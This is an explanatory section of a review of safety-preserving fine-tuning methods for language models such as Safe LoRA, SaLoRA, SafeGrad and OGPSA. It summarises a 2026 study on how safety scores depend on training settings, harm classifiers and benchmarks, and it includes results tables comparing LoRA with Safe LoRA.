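Even with the right controls, a comparison depends on how safety is measured. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the National Research Council of Canada, examines how much the results depend on settings, prompts and judge. The researchers point out that the Safe LoRA and SaLoRA experiments differed in the layers adapted, the ranks, learning rates and numbers of epochs (passes through the data), and the questions and judges used to test safety. They propose choosing the training settings that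 give the best accuracy on the new task, as a developer normally would, and measuring safety with those settings.

They used LoRA to fine-tune two Llama models (Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two Qwen models (Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-8B). The training data came from five harmless datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K, Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). For each model and dataset, they tried adapters of rank 16 and 64, on either the query and value matrices or all the linear layers. This gave 80 training runs of five epochs each, with one saved model per epoch, or 400 in total.

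The safety evaluation used 1,840 harmful prompts: 700 from BeaverTails-Eval, 500 more from BeaverTails that GPT-4o had labelled as harmful in intent, 440 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from XSTest. Llama Guard 3 judged whether each response was harmful. For some models, SORRY-Bench's judge also assessed whether responses complied with the request.

Safety generally got worse in the first one or two epochs and then recovered, while accuracy on the new task kept rising. By the last epoch, average safety was about the same as before fine-tuning for the two 8-billion-parameter models, better for Qwen-3-4B (which had started with 27.0% harmful responses), and worse only for Llama-3.2-1B.

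These results complicate any measurement of retention. Projection would have more damage to prevent after one epoch of training than after five. If Qwen-3-4B became safer after training with projection, projection might not have contributed to the improvement, because ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K lowered the model's harmful rate from 27.0% to 8.5%. However, the datasets contained no deliberately harmful examples, so the study doesn't show that safety would recover in the attacks that SafeGrad and GuardSpace are meant to resist.

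### Incoherent answers counted as unsafe

Fine-tuning on ARC and BoolQ made some models answer everything, even harmful requests, with a single letter or word. In one prompt, the user said they had killed a friend and asked for a guide to destroying the evidence. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard 3 classified that reply as unsafe.

This was common enough to distort the scores. A Qwen-3-4B model trained on ARC gave mostly single-character responses, and Llama Guard 3 marked many of them as unsafe. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a language model (here GPT-2) to predict. The average rate of responses that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful rose with perplexity. The researchers conclude that the classifier was counting a loss of ability as a loss of safety, and recommend reporting perplexity alongside safety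 scores.

The same problem could affect the evidence for SafeGrad. Yi and colleagues also used Llama Guard 3, and their main task trained models to label film reviews. SafeGrad's KL loss keeps responses to harmful prompts close to the original model's, so it should prevent one-word replies as well as harmful ones, and the classifier might score both effects as safety. But this can't explain most of the benefit. On GSM8K, where the model learns to write out solutions, SafeGrad was also much safer than plain fine-tuning. The published example of an unsafe response from plain fine-tuning is also fluent and clearly harmful.

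### When judges and benchmarks disagree

In the Canadian study, the SORRY-Bench judge measured compliance and Llama Guard 3 measured harm. For models trained on Alpaca, the judges generally found more compliance than harm. The researchers take this to mean that some responses were safe without being refusals, such as explanations of why a request is dangerous. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. They agreed more closely for larger models, perhaps because those models' responses were more coherent.

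This affects how to read OGPSA's results, because three of its four safety benchmarks count refusals. For example, Qwen's refusal rate on WildChat fell. This would be a loss of safety if the extra answers were harmful, but not if they were safe, and the refusal rate alone doesn't show which they were.

The choice of harmful prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was much safer than the original model on the SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on the BeaverTails prompts with harmful intent. An earlier study by three of the four researchers found that small changes to the evaluation, such as a different sampling temperature, can substantially alter safety scores.

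### Retesting Safe LoRA

The researchers then compared ordinary LoRA with Safe LoRA, using code adapted from Hsu and colleagues' release. For each model and task, they searched over rank, layers and epochs and selected the most accurate version of each method. The table gives task accuracy, then the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful. Before fine-tuning, the harmful rates were 9.4% for Llama-3.2-1B, 5.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, 27.0% for Qwen-3-4B and 6.8% for Qwen-3-8B.

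| Task and method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, LoRA | 35.8 / 11.2 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 76.8 / 7.0 |
| GSM8K, Safe LoRA | 32.7 / 7.2 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 81.6 / 5.9 |
| Science10k, LoRA | 55.4 / 10.8 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 75.3 / 14.2 | 77.7 / 5.7 |
| Science10k, Safe LoRA | 47.4 / 8.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 76.8 / 8.3 | 75.9 / 9.7 |
| ARC, LoRA | 68.6 / 10.7 | 85.6 / 6.5 | 86.9 / 48.7 | 91.0 / 35.8 |
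| ARC, Safe LoRA | 67.6 / 4.8 | 85.6 / 5.2 | 85.9 / 5.8 | 91.8 / 18.6 |
| BoolQ, LoRA | 87.3 / 17.1 | 90.8 / 7.8 | 90.1 / 5.2 | 91.3 / 7.1 |
| BoolQ, Safe LoRA | 86.6 / 17.1 | 90.7 / 10.0 | 89.9 / 5.2 | 90.9 / 8.2 |

Safe LoRA was safer than LoRA in ten of the 16 comparisons, less safe in four and practically equal in two. On average, it lowered the harmful rate by 4.7 percentage points and accuracy by about half a point. But 89% of the total reduction in harmful responses came from ARC, mostly from the two Qwen models, and incoherent answers probably inflated those models' LoRA scores. On the other three tasks, the average reduction was only 0.7 points.

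Safe LoRA seems to have made the models' answers more coherent after training on ARC and BoolQ. That is useful to a developer, but it is not the same as preserving refusals, which is the method's purpose. On GSM8K, where models write out full solutions, Safe LoRA lowered the harmful rate of all four models by 1.2 to 4.0 points. This is better evidence that it can preserve safety, though the reductions are small.

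LoRA and Safe LoRA had accuracies within about one point of each other in nine of the comparisons: all eight on ARC and BoolQ, and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. Safe LoRA was clearly safer in all four on ARC and the one on GSM8K. On BoolQ, it was no safer than LoRA for two models and slightly less safe for the other two.

The researchers also selected the safest version of Safe LoRA for each model and task. Llama-3.1-8B then gave only 2.5% harmful responses after training on GSM8K, but its accuracy was 49.7%, close to the original model's 45.9%, so it had lost most of what it learned in fine-tuning. This version also has an unfair advantage over the LoRA models in the table, because the researchers selected it for low harmfulness and the LoRA models for accuracy. Selecting the safest LoRA model as well would have shown how much of the benefit came from selection.

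Safe LoRA didn't always produce a safer model than LoRA. After Qwen-3-8B was trained on Science10k, even the safest Safe LoRA version gave harmful responses 6.6% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the most accurate LoRA version. The Safe LoRA version was also ten points less accurate.

### Results at different model sizes

The main experiments on these methods use open models with about 1 to 9 billion weights, far smaller than the strongest current models. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested OGPSA on three sizes of Qwen-2.5. The table gives IFEval scores before and after DPO.

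| Model size | Before training | DPO | DPO + OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 22.55 | 16.08 | 22.37 |
| 3 billion | 54.71 | 52.49 | 52.87 |
| 7 billion | 64.33 | 63.22 | 63.40 |

Projection recovered nearly all of the smallest model's loss, but only about a sixth of the smaller losses that DPO caused in the two larger models. DPO also lowered the smallest model's refusal rate on the Stereotype benchmark from 94.4% to 65.5%, but the rate was 99.2% when Sun, Zhang and colleagues added projection. The larger models refused at least 98% of those prompts with or without projection.

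Model family and training method seem to affect the need for projection at least as much as model size does in this range. With SFT instead of DPO, projection raised the 7-billion-weight model's IFEval score by 5.7 points, more than twice the gain in the 3-billion-weight model. Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model in the OGPSA experiments, lost 26 points on IFEval under DPO.

Li, Si and colleagues tested SaLoRA on a 13-billion-weight Llama model, and Sun, Liu and colleagues used SAVeR² to train the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1. R1 became much safer and lost little knowledge, which suggests that the full training recipe can work on very large models. But the ablation that isolates SAVeR²'s gradient correction used a 7-billion-weight model, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed to R1's result.
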